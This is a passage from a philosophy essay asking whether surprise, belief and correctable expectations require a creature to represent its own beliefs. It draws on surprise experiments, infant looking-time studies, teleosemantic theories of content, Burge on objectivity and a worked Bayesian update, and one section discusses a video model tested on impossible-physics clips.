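Reisenzein's theory does support Davidson's other claim, that surprise presupposes belief. Like other representationalists, he thinks a sentence is one of Mary's beliefs because of its role in her mind, and part of that role is to cause surprise if the sentence turns out to be false. But he built the theory for humans and assumes an inner language that a dog may not have, so we can't use his theory to decide whether the dog on the platform has beliefs.

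The effects of surprise begin quickly. Reisenzein and colleagues describe experiments in which Gernot Horstmann had people tap a key about eight times a second. When an unexpected object appeared on the screen, they stopped tapping as early as 200 milliseconds later, although seeing something hardly interferes with tapping. In other experiments, people's eyes first reached a surprising object after about 400 milliseconds. These timings don't rule out a very fast judgment, but the thought "I believed something false" would be an odd explanation for a missed tap.

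More reflective processes may follow. *Artificial Surprise* (Macedo, 2009) describes a model in which a surprised person typically verifies the discrepancy, looks for its cause, considers whether the event is good or bad for her, and decides whether she needs to respond. Verifying comes closest to the thought Davidson has in mind, because she may ask whether she heard or reasoned correctly. But a person or a dog can also verify the discrepancy by looking at the track again.

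Surprised people usually look for the cause of the event. In one pair of experiments that Reisenzein and colleagues describe, people judged a series of photographed faces, the last of which was their own, taken in secret by the experimenters. Most looked around for a hidden camera or asked the experimenter about the picture. They wanted to know how it had got there, which didn't require them to consider what they had believed a moment earlier.

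### Surprise at what one never thought about

The man with the coin had a belief about his pocket before he emptied it. But people are often surprised by things they had never considered. Emiliano Lorini and Cristiano Castelfranchi, whose computational model Macedo also reviews, distinguish several kinds of surprise partly for this reason.

In their main example of what they call mismatch-based surprise, a man runs into the station in Florence at exactly eight o'clock to catch the train to Rome and finds that it isn't there. His surprise has three conditions. He perceives one thing (the track is empty), he is checking for another (the train is standing there), and he believes that the two are incompatible. The intensity of his surprise equals the probability he had given to the train being there.

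Astonishment, by contrast, can occur when what someone is waiting for may still happen. Mary has told Bill that she will come to his office at six, and he is waiting for her knock. At 5:53 someone knocks, and Bill opens the door to a policeman. Mary may still come at six, but Bill is astonished because, when he draws on his background knowledge, he finds a policeman at his door very improbable. He may already have an estimate of this probability, or he may have to infer it on the spot. The intensity of his astonishment equals the probability of there being no policeman at the door.

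When mismatch-based surprise and astonishment occur together, astonishment is at least as intense. If a perceived event A rules out an expected event E, then not-A is true whenever E happens, so not-A is at least as probable as E. Suppose the passenger gives her usual train a probability of 0.9, but a steam locomotive pulls in instead. Her mismatch-based surprise has an intensity of 0.9. If she would have given a steam locomotive a probability of 0.001, her astonishment has an intensity of 0.999.

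To meet the conditions for mismatch-based surprise, the man in Florence needs a belief about trains and tracks, but he doesn't have to believe that he believed the train would be there. Bill doesn't need to think about himself to find a policeman improbable either, although astonishment seems more reflective because a person might naturally express it by saying "I would never have expected that", which is a remark about herself.

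Roberto Casati and Elena Pasquinelli argue that some expectations are volatile, meaning that they form only at the moment they fail. Suppose the passenger steps onto the platform and finds that it has a carpet. It would be strange to say she had been expecting bare concrete all the way from the ticket hall. If some expectations are volatile, the sight of the carpet may itself have produced the expectation it conflicts with.

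This is awkward for Davidson, who describes surprise as awareness of a contrast between one's earlier and present beliefs. He could reply that the passenger already believed the platform had no carpet, since she would have said so if asked. But as Baumann's distinction suggests, she may only have been disposed to form that belief. If so, her surprise cannot be the thought that a belief she already held was false.

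### Mismatch responses in sleep and coma

The brain responds to unexpected sounds even when a person isn't paying attention to them. If someone hears the same tone many times and then a different one, electrodes on the scalp record an extra negative wave within about a quarter of a second. Researchers call this the mismatch negativity, and many interpret it as a prediction error. Catherine Fischer and colleagues (1999) found it in about a quarter of 128 comatose patients, most of whom later regained consciousness.

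On this interpretation, a brain can signal a mismatch while the patient shows no sign of awareness. A simpler explanation is that the neurons that respond to a repeated tone may respond more weakly each time, while those that respond to the new tone have not yet weakened. The new tone would then produce a larger response even if the brain had predicted nothing.

Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) designed a more demanding test of prediction. Listeners hear groups of five short tones. In some blocks, most groups consist of four identical tones and a different fifth one. The fifth tone breaks the pattern within its group, but listeners have good reason to expect it. The occasional group of five identical tones should surprise them. Attentive listeners' brains respond to both the different fifth tone and the rare group, but the response to the rare group disappears when listeners are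 distracted.

Melanie Strauss and colleagues (2015) used the test on people who fell asleep. The response to rare groups disappeared. Part of the response to a different fifth tone remained, but not the component that the researchers attribute to prediction error. They concluded that the rest was largely adaptation to repeated tones. Athina Tzovara and colleagues (2015) reported responses to the rare groups in some comatose patients, but other researchers dispute their interpretation. The evidence that unconscious brains detect failed predictions is therefore weaker than the name "mismatch negativity" suggests.

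If the signal does occur in coma, it creates a problem for theories that identify surprise with a mismatch signal, such as that of Reisenzein and colleagues, who treat the feeling of surprise as an effect of the signal. They would have to say either that a comatose patient can be surprised by a tone without feeling it, or that her auditory system produces a different signal from the one in their theory. The second answer is more plausible, since their comparator works on a person's whole understanding of her situation. Even if the patient's response falls short of surprise, the reason need not be that it lacks a judgment about her beliefs, since she also can't turn towards the sound, wonder about it or act on it.

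### Why infants look longer

Karen Wynn (1992) ran the experiment in which infants saw one toy where there should have been two. She tested 32 five-month-olds. Half saw a doll on a stage, then a screen hid it and a hand placed a second doll behind the screen. The other half saw two dolls, and the hand took one away after the screen went up. The screen then dropped to reveal one doll or two. Infants who had watched the addition looked longer at one doll than the other group did, and those who had watched the subtraction looked longer at two. In a further experiment, infants who had watched the addition looked longer at three dolls than at two.

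Roskies attributes the longer looks to surprise, but infants also look longer for other reasons. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks (2002) pointed out that the wrong answer in Wynn's main experiment was also the number of dolls the infants had seen at the start, one before the addition and two before the subtraction. The infants may have preferred the familiar display. A general preference for looking at more things could explain their interest in three dolls.

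Some laboratories have failed to repeat Wynn's result. Joanna Christodoulou and colleagues (2017) combined a dozen studies with 550 infants and found a modest overall effect in the direction Wynn reported. Infants probably do look longer at wrong answers, then, but the analysis doesn't establish why.

Even if familiarity does not explain the effect, the infants may not have been surprised. Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012), in *Surprise*, distinguish surprise from startle at a sudden loud noise and from the orienting reaction to something new or significant. An infant may look longer at an unusual sight without having expected anything else. Researchers can address this by making the unexpected event a familiar one, but in Wynn's experiment the infants may then have looked longer because the event was familiar.

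Facial expressions are a poor guide to whether someone is surprised. In most experiments that change a stimulus without warning, only about 10 per cent of adults show even part of the typical surprised expression (raised eyebrows, wide eyes and an open mouth). When adults opened the laboratory door and found a strange room outside, about 30 per cent did, according to Reisenzein and colleagues. An infant who shows no surprise on its face may be as surprised as these adults were.

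If Wynn's infants looked longer because they saw the wrong number of dolls, they must have kept track of dolls they could no longer see, even if they formed an expectation about the number only when the screen came down. That is much more than a departure board can do with a train, and it is good evidence that infants represent hidden objects. But an infant can keep track of a doll without keeping track of her own representation of it.

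### When children understand surprise

When experimenters ask them directly, children who understand false belief often don't know what surprises people, though we might expect them to if surprise consisted in the thought that one's belief was false. Julie Hadwin and Josef Perner found in 1991 that children under five or six fail to predict that someone with a false belief will be surprised.

In another experiment, by Rhonda MacLaren and David Olson (1993), children saw two identical containers, such as Smarties tubes. One held its usual contents, and the other held something else, such as rocks. The children had to say which would surprise a puppet that had not looked inside. Five- and six-year-olds chose the container with unexpected contents. Four-year-olds tended to choose the one with nicer contents, such as sweets rather than rocks, apparently because they thought of a surprise as something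 like a present.

*The belief-based emotion of surprise* (Ruffman and Keenan, 1996) reports three experiments and concludes that children build a new concept of surprise as they grow older. *Surprise! 20-month-old infants understand the emotional consequences of false beliefs* (Scott, 2017) describes one of the tasks. Two puppets, John and Katy, want to take their grandmother either a spoon or a plaster in a box. While John is outside, Katy puts the spoon in the box and leaves. The experimenter then swaps it for the plaster. Katy now has a false belief about what is in the box, and John doesn't know which object it holds. The question is who is surprised when they both look inside.

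Only the seven- and eight-year-olds reliably chose Katy. Children aged four to six chose at random, as if finding out something new were surprising in itself. Their answer is wrong but not absurd, because if John thought the spoon and the plaster were equally likely, the improbability formula gives his surprise a value of 0.5. The contrast formula gives 0, which is closer to how the older children saw it.

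Many four-year-olds pass the usual false-belief test, but children don't connect false belief with surprise until later. This is unexpected if surprise just is a thought about a false belief. Davidson could answer that a child may think "I was wrong" without knowing that adults call this being surprised. That is possible, but he would need other evidence that surprised toddlers have that thought.

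Less direct tests suggest that younger children understand more than their answers show. In *2.5-Year-Olds Express Suspense When Others Approach Reality With False Expectations*, Moll, Khalulyan and Moffett put on puppet shows for two groups of 32 children. In one story, Cookie Monster leaves a box of cookies on stage, and someone takes cookies out while he is away. As he returned to the box, the researchers filmed the children's faces to look for signs of tension, such as bitten lips, smirks and furrowed brows.

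In the first experiment, half of the children saw some stories in which the main puppet had a false belief and others in which it had no definite expectation. They showed tension in 53 per cent of the false-belief stories and 9 per cent of the others. The other half saw false-belief stories and stories in which the puppet had watched the damage happen, and showed tension about equally often in both (31 and 28 per cent). The researchers suspected that the children felt sorry for a puppet that knew someone had harmed it on purpose. In the second experiment, the damage was accidental. One group showed tension in 44 per cent of false-belief stories and 6 per cent of true-belief stories, and the other group in 41 per cent of false-belief stories and 9 per cent of stories in which the puppet was ignorant.

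The second experiment gives the clearer result. But every change in these stories was for the worse, so the children may have expected the puppet to be disappointed rather than surprised. A story in which the puppet comes back to find more cookies than it left would help show which they expected.

Scott tested even younger children, 20-month-olds, who watched a woman put three marbles into each of two cylinders and shake them so that both rattled. While she was away, a man emptied one. When she returned and shook both again, the infants expected her to look surprised at the silent cylinder. They did not expect this if she had been able to see that one cylinder had been emptied but not which one. Scott acknowledges that the infants may understand only that people make surprised faces when they discover a mistake, without attributing any feeling to them.

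Her conclusion rests on the same kind of evidence as Wynn's, in this case how long the infants looked when the woman showed surprise at the wrong cylinder. If that conclusion is right, infants may already have the concept that Davidson thinks surprise requires. But infants who can think that a woman is wrong about a cylinder may still react to a missing doll without thinking that they were wrong themselves.

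### A surprise test for a video model

In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues applied the infant method to V-JEPA, a neural network developed at Meta. Its developers trained it by hiding parts of videos and having it predict an abstract summary of each missing part rather than every pixel. They gave it no text and no goals, so once trained, it is close to a pure predictor.

The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of short clips, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible clip, an object might go behind a screen and be gone when the screen was removed. V-JEPA used the frames it had seen to predict a summary of the frames to come. The researchers measured surprise as the distance between this prediction and the summary the network produced from the actual frames. V-JEPA passed a pair if the impossible clip produced more surprise. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

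V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, a set of computer-generated clips, and 66 and 62 per cent on two other sets, GRASP and InfLevel-lab. Untrained networks of the same design scored close to chance, so its success came from training. Models that predicted pixels did much worse than V-JEPA, as did language models that could take video as input.

The lower scores are partly because V-JEPA's predictions drew on only a few seconds of video, while some tests require a viewer to remember an earlier demonstration, for instance that a container has no bottom. V-JEPA also did better on tests of whether objects persist than on tests of how they interact. In June 2025 a Meta group that included Garrido released a harder test, IntPhys 2, with more complex scenes. Most of the models they tried scored near chance, while people were almost always right.

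A high score is evidence about what V-JEPA predicts. If an object goes behind a screen and the network predicts that it will still be there afterwards, its predictions take account of something that is no longer visible. That is a considerable achievement for a system that learned only from video, and philosophers can acknowledge it while still denying that a pure predictor has beliefs.

The score does not show that V-JEPA was surprised, even in the weak sense that might apply to the program with the track sensor. V-JEPA supplied the predictions and the summaries of what followed, but the researchers' code compared them and recorded the error. Similar errors had changed the network's connections during training, but training was over by the time of the test, and V-JEPA processed the next clip in the same way whether or not the last one had shown a possible event. Wynn's infants, by contrast,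 responded to the events themselves by looking longer, whatever the reason.

An engineer could feed the prediction error back into the system, so that it replayed a clip whenever the error was large and adjusted its later predictions. The system would then have expectations, and its replays would resemble an infant's long look more closely than any error score does. It would still not need to represent any of its predictions as a belief or as false.

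## How a prediction can be wrong for the system that made it

A prediction is false if it has a correctness condition (a way the world must be for the prediction to be accurate) and the world isn't that way. The correctness condition of "the train will arrive at 17:05" is that the train arrives at 17:05. If it doesn't, the prediction is false even if nobody checks.

The clock outside the main station in Bologna stands at 10:25 to commemorate the bomb that went off there at that time on 2 August 1980, so it isn't wrong at any hour. An ordinary station clock that had stopped with its hands in the same position would be wrong for almost the whole day, because its users want it to tell the time.

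Davidson said much the same about devices, and concluded that only a creature that grasps the possibility of error has a standard of its own. But a system might also have its own standard because of what it needs, does or has learned. To find out whether this is possible, we first have to explain how a state comes to be about an event that hasn't happened.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains mistakes by distinguishing a representation's target from its content. In its example, you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The target is what your brain state is supposed to represent on this occasion, which is the paper, and the content is cat. You are mistaken because the target doesn't fit the content. When the dog waits for its owner's train, the target of its prediction is whatever happens on that stretch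 of track in the next few minutes. Those minutes come even if the train doesn't, so the prediction has a target it can be wrong about, though it is harder to say where its content comes from.

### A train that never comes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal theories of mental content* (2010) says that, according to causal theories, thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. In the crudest version, a state represents whatever causes states of its type. That version can't explain the mistake about the paper, because if paper sometimes causes the state, then paper is part of what the state represents, and you weren't mistaken.

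The view that a belief is about whatever caused it does worse with predictions. Suppose a dog is waiting on a platform at 17:00, expecting a train that is due at 17:05. The train's arrival can't have caused that expectation, because the train is either cancelled or arrives after the dog already expects it. The difficulty therefore affects true predictions as well as false ones. The expectation was perhaps caused by the afternoon light and the walk to the station. But if it were about those, it couldn't be wrong, since the light and the walk were real.

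A more careful causal theorist can say that a state gets its content in perception and keeps it when we use the state in thought. Passing trains have often caused a certain state in the dog, and the dog now uses that state when there is no train to see. This may explain why its expectation is about a train and not a bus. But it doesn't explain why the expectation is about a future train, since the dog can't have encountered a future train, and a memory of yesterday's train could draw on the same past encounters.

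### What a state is for

Fred Dretske's theory begins with indication. In his strict sense, a state R indicates a condition C if, given suitable background conditions, P(C | R) = 1. C doesn't have to cause R. Suppose every train passes a switch up the line that rings a bell at the station, and the train arrives three minutes later. The ringing indicates the arrival before it happens, because the train's passing the switch leads to both.

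Indication by itself can't be mistaken. If the bell rings and no train follows, the bell didn't indicate an arrival. Dretske explains error by appealing to functions, since a thing can fail to do what it is for. A gland that can't secrete its hormone still has the function of secreting it. Suppose the bell puts the dog's brain into a certain state, and because that state indicates arrivals, the dog learns to respond to it by going to the platform edge. This gives the state the function of indicating arrivals. If a train breaks down after passing the switch, the state occurs without performing its function, and the dog has misrepresented what will happen.

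But why should the state's function be to indicate the train's arrival rather than its passing the switch? The state indicated both while the dog was learning. On the day of the breakdown the train did pass the switch, so if that is what the state represents, the dog made no mistake. Dretske saw the same problem in bacteria whose internal magnets steer them away from oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. Their internal magnets have misrepresented something if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. This problem is especially likely to arise with predictions, because they usually rely on an earlier sign that may be genuine even when the prediction fails.

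Dretske answered in 1986 that the creature must be able to learn new signs of the same thing without limit. The dog can learn to expect the train from the bell, from the crossing gates, or from people picking up their bags. No fixed list covers every sign it could learn to use, but all of them are signs of the train's arrival. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, when the list is complete. Dretske could appeal to the signs a creature could have learned, though Loewer wasn't sure this would work. The requirement also implies that an animal's inborn perceptual states can never misrepresent anything. In 1988 Dretske dropped learning as a condition for having content at all.

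His idea about new signs does suggest experiments. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) describes one he ran with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber on ravens, which guard their hidden food more carefully when another raven is watching. Skeptics had suggested that the birds respond only to another bird's line of gaze. The researchers taught ravens to look through a peephole to steal food that a person had hidden. Later, the ravens hid food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They could see no other bird and had never hidden food near a peephole, but they behaved as they did when a raven was watching them. This behavior would be hard to explain if they had been representing only line of gaze.

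Strict indication also has difficulty with trains that don't come. If one train in a hundred broke down while the dog was learning, the probability of an arrival given the bell was 0.99, so the bell never strictly indicated arrivals and the dog's state couldn't have been recruited for doing so. Relaxing the requirement solves this but, as Buckner points out, a state correlates to some degree with many things at once, which leaves open which of them it represents.

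Ruth Millikan looks instead at how a representation is used. In her terms, one system produces a representation and another consumes it, and the two may be different animals or parts of the same one. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* explains the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the call for a leopard, look up when they hear the one for an eagle, and look down when they hear the one for a snake. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive.

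This account works for expectations about the future. The consumer of the dog's expectation is whatever keeps it standing at the platform edge. On past afternoons, waiting there succeeded because the owner soon stepped off a train. The expectation's correctness condition lies in the future because that success does, and it doesn't matter that the arrival couldn't have caused the expectation. A train that passes the switch and then breaks down doesn't make the expectation correct, since it brings nobody home.

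The dog's success, though, depends on its owner arriving rather than his train. If he got a lift and walked onto the platform at the usual time, the dog's waiting would work just as well. On Millikan's account, its expectation is probably closer to "he will be here soon" than to "his train will arrive", which seems right for a dog. It is less clear how the account should treat the passenger's prediction that a train on the opposite platform will be late, since she doesn't act on it. The prediction might get its content from her other thoughts about trains and lateness, which she does use.

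Both philosophers hold that the relevant functions come from history, either the animal's own learning or the evolution of its species. This already provides a standard that no designer or user has set. But a state could be wrong by that standard without the animal being able to find out.

### Errors the system can detect

Mark Bickhard objects in *Interaction and Representation* that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's explain at best how an observer could judge a frog to be in error. Suppose the frog shoots its tongue at a pebble. To know that its internal state was wrong by Dretske's or Millikan's standard, the frog would have to compare the pebble with what states of that type had been selected for, and no frog can do that. Bickhard argues that a state represents something for the frog itself only if the frog can, at least potentially, detect when the state is wrong.

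He begins with an animal that has to choose what to do. A frog that sees a fly can flick out its tongue and eat, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it will probably jump into the water. Something in the frog must mark which interactions are available and link each one to the internal condition it should lead to, such as the condition the frog is in after catching food. The links need only be like pointers in a computer program, which can direct the machine to one of its own routines without describing it. When the frog flicks out its tongue, it either enters the expected condition or doesn't, and either result can affect what it does next.

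For the frog's tongue flick to succeed, the thing in front of it has to be edible and within reach. These are the truth conditions of the frog's anticipation, but the frog doesn't have to represent them. It presupposes them, much as someone walking downstairs in the dark presupposes another step and discovers that there isn't one. Bickhard calls this implicit representation. In his view, the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat, not the fly.

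In this theory, every representation is partly about the future, because it anticipates what some interaction would lead to. A train doesn't need to have caused the dog's anticipation. The dog goes to its usual spot, and its present condition is linked to the condition it is in when it greets its owner. It doesn't enter that condition, so it keeps watching and pacing. Its anticipation was wrong, and it can detect the failure without thinking about its own mind.

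The dog's anticipation seems to be conditional, however, something like "if I wait here, he will come". The passenger believes that the train will arrive whether or not she waits for it. Bickhard suggests how a creature might get from conditional anticipations to beliefs like hers. A child can chew, drop or throw a toy block, and each of these indicates that she could do the others. This set of possibilities stays the same if she puts the block in a box, but not if someone burns it. In Bickhard's view, to represent an object in the simplest way is to have a stable network of possibilities like this one. A representation of a train might be a larger network of the same kind, but he offers this as a sketch, and it isn't obvious that such a network would ever let a creature think of a train arriving when nobody is there to meet it.

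The ordinary departure board and the original forecasting program detect nothing. The board with the track sensor is a harder case for Bickhard, because if detecting a mismatch were enough, the board's prediction would be wrong for the board itself.

Bickhard's theory of functions gives him a reason to deny this. He says that a process serves a function for a system if it helps to keep that system going. The heart of a lion that had popped into existence a moment ago would therefore have a function, even though it had no history. A flame produces the heat that keeps it burning and the air currents that bring it oxygen, but a chemical bath that needs a constant supply of fresh ingredients lasts only as long as something else provides them. The board resembles the bath, because the railway company supplies its power whether or not its prediction comes true. The company might scrap a board that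 was often wrong, but then accuracy would keep the board going only because passengers care about it.

The dog's anticipation doesn't obviously keep the dog alive either, since the dog would get its dinner at home even if it never went to the station again. Bickhard can say that the ability to anticipate keeps dogs alive in general, even if this use of it doesn't. But then he has to move from what a particular process does to what processes of its type usually do, and he admits that he has left much of that work undone.

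### A standard that comes from correction

Beisecker puts more weight on what happens after a failure. In *The Importance of Being Erroneous* (1999), he argues that expectations open to correction can give an animal its own standard of correctness. In his dissertation, *Recipes for the Simple-Minded*, he presents this account as an answer to Daniel Dennett, who had argued that nothing, not even a person, is right or wrong about the world except relative to the purposes evolution or a designer made it for. Beisecker accepts this for maps and calculators, and perhaps for frogs. But he holds that some animals have internal structures, which he calls expectations, that partly govern what they do. These animals revise their expectations after a violation, and they treat some outcomes as failures by changing how they will act.

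Beisecker also thinks these animals pursue goals, in a way we can understand without knowing what evolution selected them for. Without this claim, a critic could say that a modification is just another change in the animal. But if the dog is trying to find its owner, whether a change is an improvement from the dog's own point of view depends on whether it leads the dog to the right platform, not on what its ancestors needed.

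He holds that an expectation can be wrong in two ways, each a way of failing to pick out a regularity in the environment. For example, the dog might expect its owner every afternoon even though he never travels on Sundays, so its expectation covers too many cases. Or it might expect him only from the front carriage even though he often gets out of the last one, so its expectation covers too few.

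The board with the sensor fails Beisecker's test, because it will show 17:05 again tomorrow however often it turns red. The program from the last section does better, because it lowers its estimate after a missed train, which usually makes its later predictions more accurate. But it isn't pursuing any goal that accuracy would help it reach, so on Beisecker's account the standard is still not its own. The dog has expectations and goals, and if it learns to skip Sundays or to watch the last carriage, it also corrects its expectations in the way he describes. If it kept turning up every day for the rest of its life after its owner had moved away, we would have more reason to doubt that this expectation was open to correction.

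Susan Hurley argues in *Making Sense of Animals* that acting for reasons is similarly independent of concepts. She holds that an animal can act for reasons of its own even if it can't apply the same reasoning to situations remote from its surroundings and needs. The dog can have its own reason for staying on the platform, though it may be unable to work out what a missing train means for anyone else's evening.

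### Detecting a failure and detecting a falsehood

The dog can't tell from the empty track what went wrong. The train may have been cancelled, the dog may have come too early, or the train may be at another platform. In the last case "his train will arrive about now" was true, and the dog was wrong about where to wait. Bickhard accepts that a failed interaction shows only that at least one of its presuppositions was false. A defender of the second-order requirement can therefore say that the dog detects a failure but not a falsehood, because to detect a falsehood the dog would have to know what was false.

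A system can also register a failure when its prediction was true. Suppose the owner gets off the train in a new coat, and the dog, upwind of him, doesn't recognise him. The dog's expectation was true, but the dog reacts as if it had failed. So "false" can't simply mean "registered as a failure". If it did, a system could never be wrong about whether its prediction had failed.

Buckner's theory offers one explanation of how a prediction can be wrong for the system that made it. A system that takes a plastic decoy for a duck may expect quacking and feathers. When these are missing, it gets an error signal that doesn't specify which part of its representation to change. It makes some change, and if that was the wrong one, more errors follow. Over many trials, the changes that reduce error tend to last. For Buckner, a representation's content is whatever it would come to indicate better if the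 system revised it through such learning. On this view, his three-year-old daughter's word "kitty" already meant cat when she applied it to a tiger at the zoo, because she was on the way to learning the difference.

The system computes its current error signal from what it predicts and perceives now. Buckner doesn't claim that future revisions cause that signal. The way the system learns now, together with the regularities in its surroundings, makes some revisions more likely than others. It can have that tendency even if it never revises again, so its present state need not depend on events that may never happen.

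So the dog can learn from its next few visits what it couldn't learn from one. If it tries the other platform and keeps finding its owner there, it has in effect discovered that the place was the problem. By the same test, frogs that never learn to stop shooting their tongues at pellets, however often they get no food, don't represent flies in Buckner's sense. They may represent something simpler, such as small dark moving specks, and if so they aren't mistaken when they shoot at pellets.

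The reply works better for representations that a creature uses repeatedly than for a single prediction. Today's missing train is a single event, and the dog may never learn why it didn't come. But if the dog's expectation had the content that his train would arrive about now, and no train arrived, the expectation was false, whether or not the dog can trace the fault. The passenger often can't trace it from the empty track either. She can think of several explanations, which the dog can't, but she has to look at the clock or ask somebody to find out which one is right. If a creature had to identify its false belief before it could count as wrong by its own standard, many human mistakes wouldn't qualify either.

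Still, the objection is right that when the dog detects a failure, it isn't thinking that something was false. But Bickhard and Beisecker require only that the dog's state have a correctness condition, and that the failure matter to the dog and guide what it does.

### Burge on objectivity

Davidson would reply that a creature can't have a view of an objective world unless it understands that its view might be wrong. Tyler Burge attacks this kind of claim, which he calls Individual Representationalism, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011) quotes his definition of it as the view that a creature can't represent the world objectively through experience unless it can represent some of the conditions that make such representation possible. Burge thinks these conditions must hold, but that nothing in the creature's psychology has to represent them.

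Burge's evidence comes from the science of perception. As a train approaches, its image on the passenger's retina grows many times larger, but she sees a train of constant size coming nearer. Her visual system separates the train's size from the changing effect of its light on her eyes. Psychologists call such abilities perceptual constancies. Burge holds that a creature begins to represent things in its surroundings, rather than only register stimulation, when it has these abilities. Perception of this kind can be inaccurate, as when a nearby model looks like a distant full-sized train.

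According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), human infants and many other animals perceive in this sense. Psychologists explain how they do it without crediting them with thoughts about appearance and reality. In Schwarz's summary in *Review of Tyler Burge*, a creature needs a suitable causal relation to its surroundings, but it doesn't need language or a conception of what makes something an object. If these explanations are right, creatures can represent an objective world without representing what makes them able to do so.

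Much of the argument's appeal comes from the distinction between what a thought depends on and what it is about, which holds for adults too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge thinks that what we represent depends partly on things outside us, such as past contact with water. But a thirsty child who thinks about water isn't thinking about her past contact with it. Similarly, beliefs may only be possible for creatures whose states can be false, but it doesn't follow that those creatures must think about falsehood.

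Burge wouldn't say that the departure board or the magnetic bacteria perceive anything. He distinguishes representing something from carrying information about it, and he thinks that under theories like Dretske's and Millikan's, states count as representations even when sensitivity and biological function already explain everything. Some defenders of these theories have responded by adding a constancy mechanism to their requirements for representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

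A defender of the second-order requirement can answer that Burge's argument concerns perception, not belief. The dog may see the track accurately without believing anything about it. Seeing is also largely involuntary, whereas a believer can ask whether to go on believing something, and perhaps only a creature with the concept of belief can ask that. This position is consistent, and the psychology of vision doesn't refute it. But the defender loses Davidson's best reason for the requirement, which was that a state can't be answerable to an objective world without the concept of belief, since perception is answerable to the world without that concept. The ability to question a belief isn't an obvious substitute, because the defender would have to explain why having a belief requires being able to question it.

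The defender could also point out that the dog doesn't perceive the train it is waiting for. Vision can keep track of a train that goes behind a signal box, but it doesn't represent one that hasn't left the previous station. Burge's evidence therefore doesn't show that the dog has an objective representation of a future arrival, but it does remove one general reason for thinking that the dog couldn't have one. The defender would need to explain why representing an absent train, unlike a visible one, requires the dog to think about its own mistakes.

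## Revising a failed expectation

At 17:06 the passenger sees an empty track. If she went on believing that her train had arrived at 17:05, something would be wrong with her. A creature that never gave up a belief, whatever it saw, would hardly have beliefs at all. Perhaps a creature can revise its beliefs only if it knows what they are, which would be another argument for the second-order requirement.

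Colin McGinn, in *The Character of Mind* (1982), and Sydney Shoemaker, in *On Knowing One's Own Mind* (1988), both connected rational revision with self-knowledge. If we apply the argument to every believer, it has three premises:

1. A believer must be rational enough to revise beliefs that conflict with its evidence.
2. To revise a belief because it conflicts with the evidence, a creature must notice the conflict.
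3. To notice the conflict, a creature must notice that it holds the belief.

Together, the premises imply that every believer can represent its own beliefs. The argument doesn't involve surprise, and in it beliefs about beliefs have a function.

Shoemaker limited the claim to an important class of cases, in which people have to investigate before they know what to change. The passenger believes that her watch is right, that the timetable is current and that she is on the correct platform. From the empty track, she can tell that something is wrong but not what. In Shoemaker's view, it is reasonable for her to investigate because she is aware of what she believes and of how badly those beliefs fit together.

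Shoemaker also asked whether a rational person could be "self-blind". Such a person would have the concept of belief but could learn about her own beliefs only as she learns about other people's, by observing what she says and does. Shoemaker thought this was impossible. A rational person can see that it would be absurd to assert "The train is coming, but I don't believe it is". She can also see that if asked whether she believes the train is coming, she should answer as if asked whether it is coming. She would then behave just like someone who knows her own beliefs, and we would have no reason to deny that she does. But this argument starts with a person who has the concept of belief, so it can't show that the dog needs that concept.

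The doubtful premise is that noticing a conflict means noticing one's belief. Suppose a passenger thinks a train arrived a minute ago and is still standing at the track, but then sees that the track is empty. The conflict is between two ways the track might be, and the passenger can notice it by thinking only about the track.

### A revision that mentions no belief

Suppose the forecasting program with the track sensor gives a probability of 0.90 to the train being on time, 0.08 to its being late and 0.02 to its being cancelled. By 17:05 the sensor has detected nothing. The program multiplies each probability by how likely an empty track would be in that case, then divides the results by their total, 0.10, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

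| The train is | Before | Chance of no train by 17:05 | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on time | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| late | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| cancelled | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The program can update again in the same way at 17:30. If only a quarter of late trains are still missing by then, and this one is, the program assigns a probability of 0.5 each to late and cancelled. A passenger with the same probabilities might start looking for a bus. Every possibility in the table is about the train, so the program has revised its estimates in light of the evidence without representing any of them as its own belief.

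A defender can object that this only describes the revision from outside. Newton's equations describe a planet's path, but the planet doesn't solve them. Similarly, Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the table, gives the probabilities a rational believer should end up with, but doesn't specify what it takes to be one.

The comparison with the planet isn't quite fair, because the program carries out the calculation. It stores the 0.08 and uses it in calculating the 0.80. So the example refutes the claim that a system must represent its own beliefs to detect a conflict with the evidence and adjust to it. It doesn't show that the program is rational or believes anything. The defender can still say that the program changes its numbers without revising a belief for a reason.

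The program's list of possibilities is also fixed. If the train came in on time at another platform, where there is no sensor, the program would still divide its probability between late and cancelled. The passenger might do better by asking herself what she had been assuming, which is the kind of case Shoemaker had in mind. But she might also look round and see a crowd on the other platform. Her questions are about platforms, watches and timetables. Thinking of her answers as assumptions helps her search more systematically, but the dog can try the other platform without doing that.

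### Responding to a reason as a reason

In *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, Hofmann discusses philosophers who hold that to revise a belief for a reason, one must recognise the reason as a reason. One of the best known, John McDowell, contrasts an animal that flees from an apparent danger with someone who can step back and ask whether the danger is a good enough reason to flee. Matthew Boyle holds that rationality is reflective by its nature. In *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2011), he argues that when a rational person believes something, her belief and her knowledge that she has it are two aspects of one state. Eric Marcus holds a similar view. Neither philosopher thinks the passenger has a belief like the dog's with a thought about it added.

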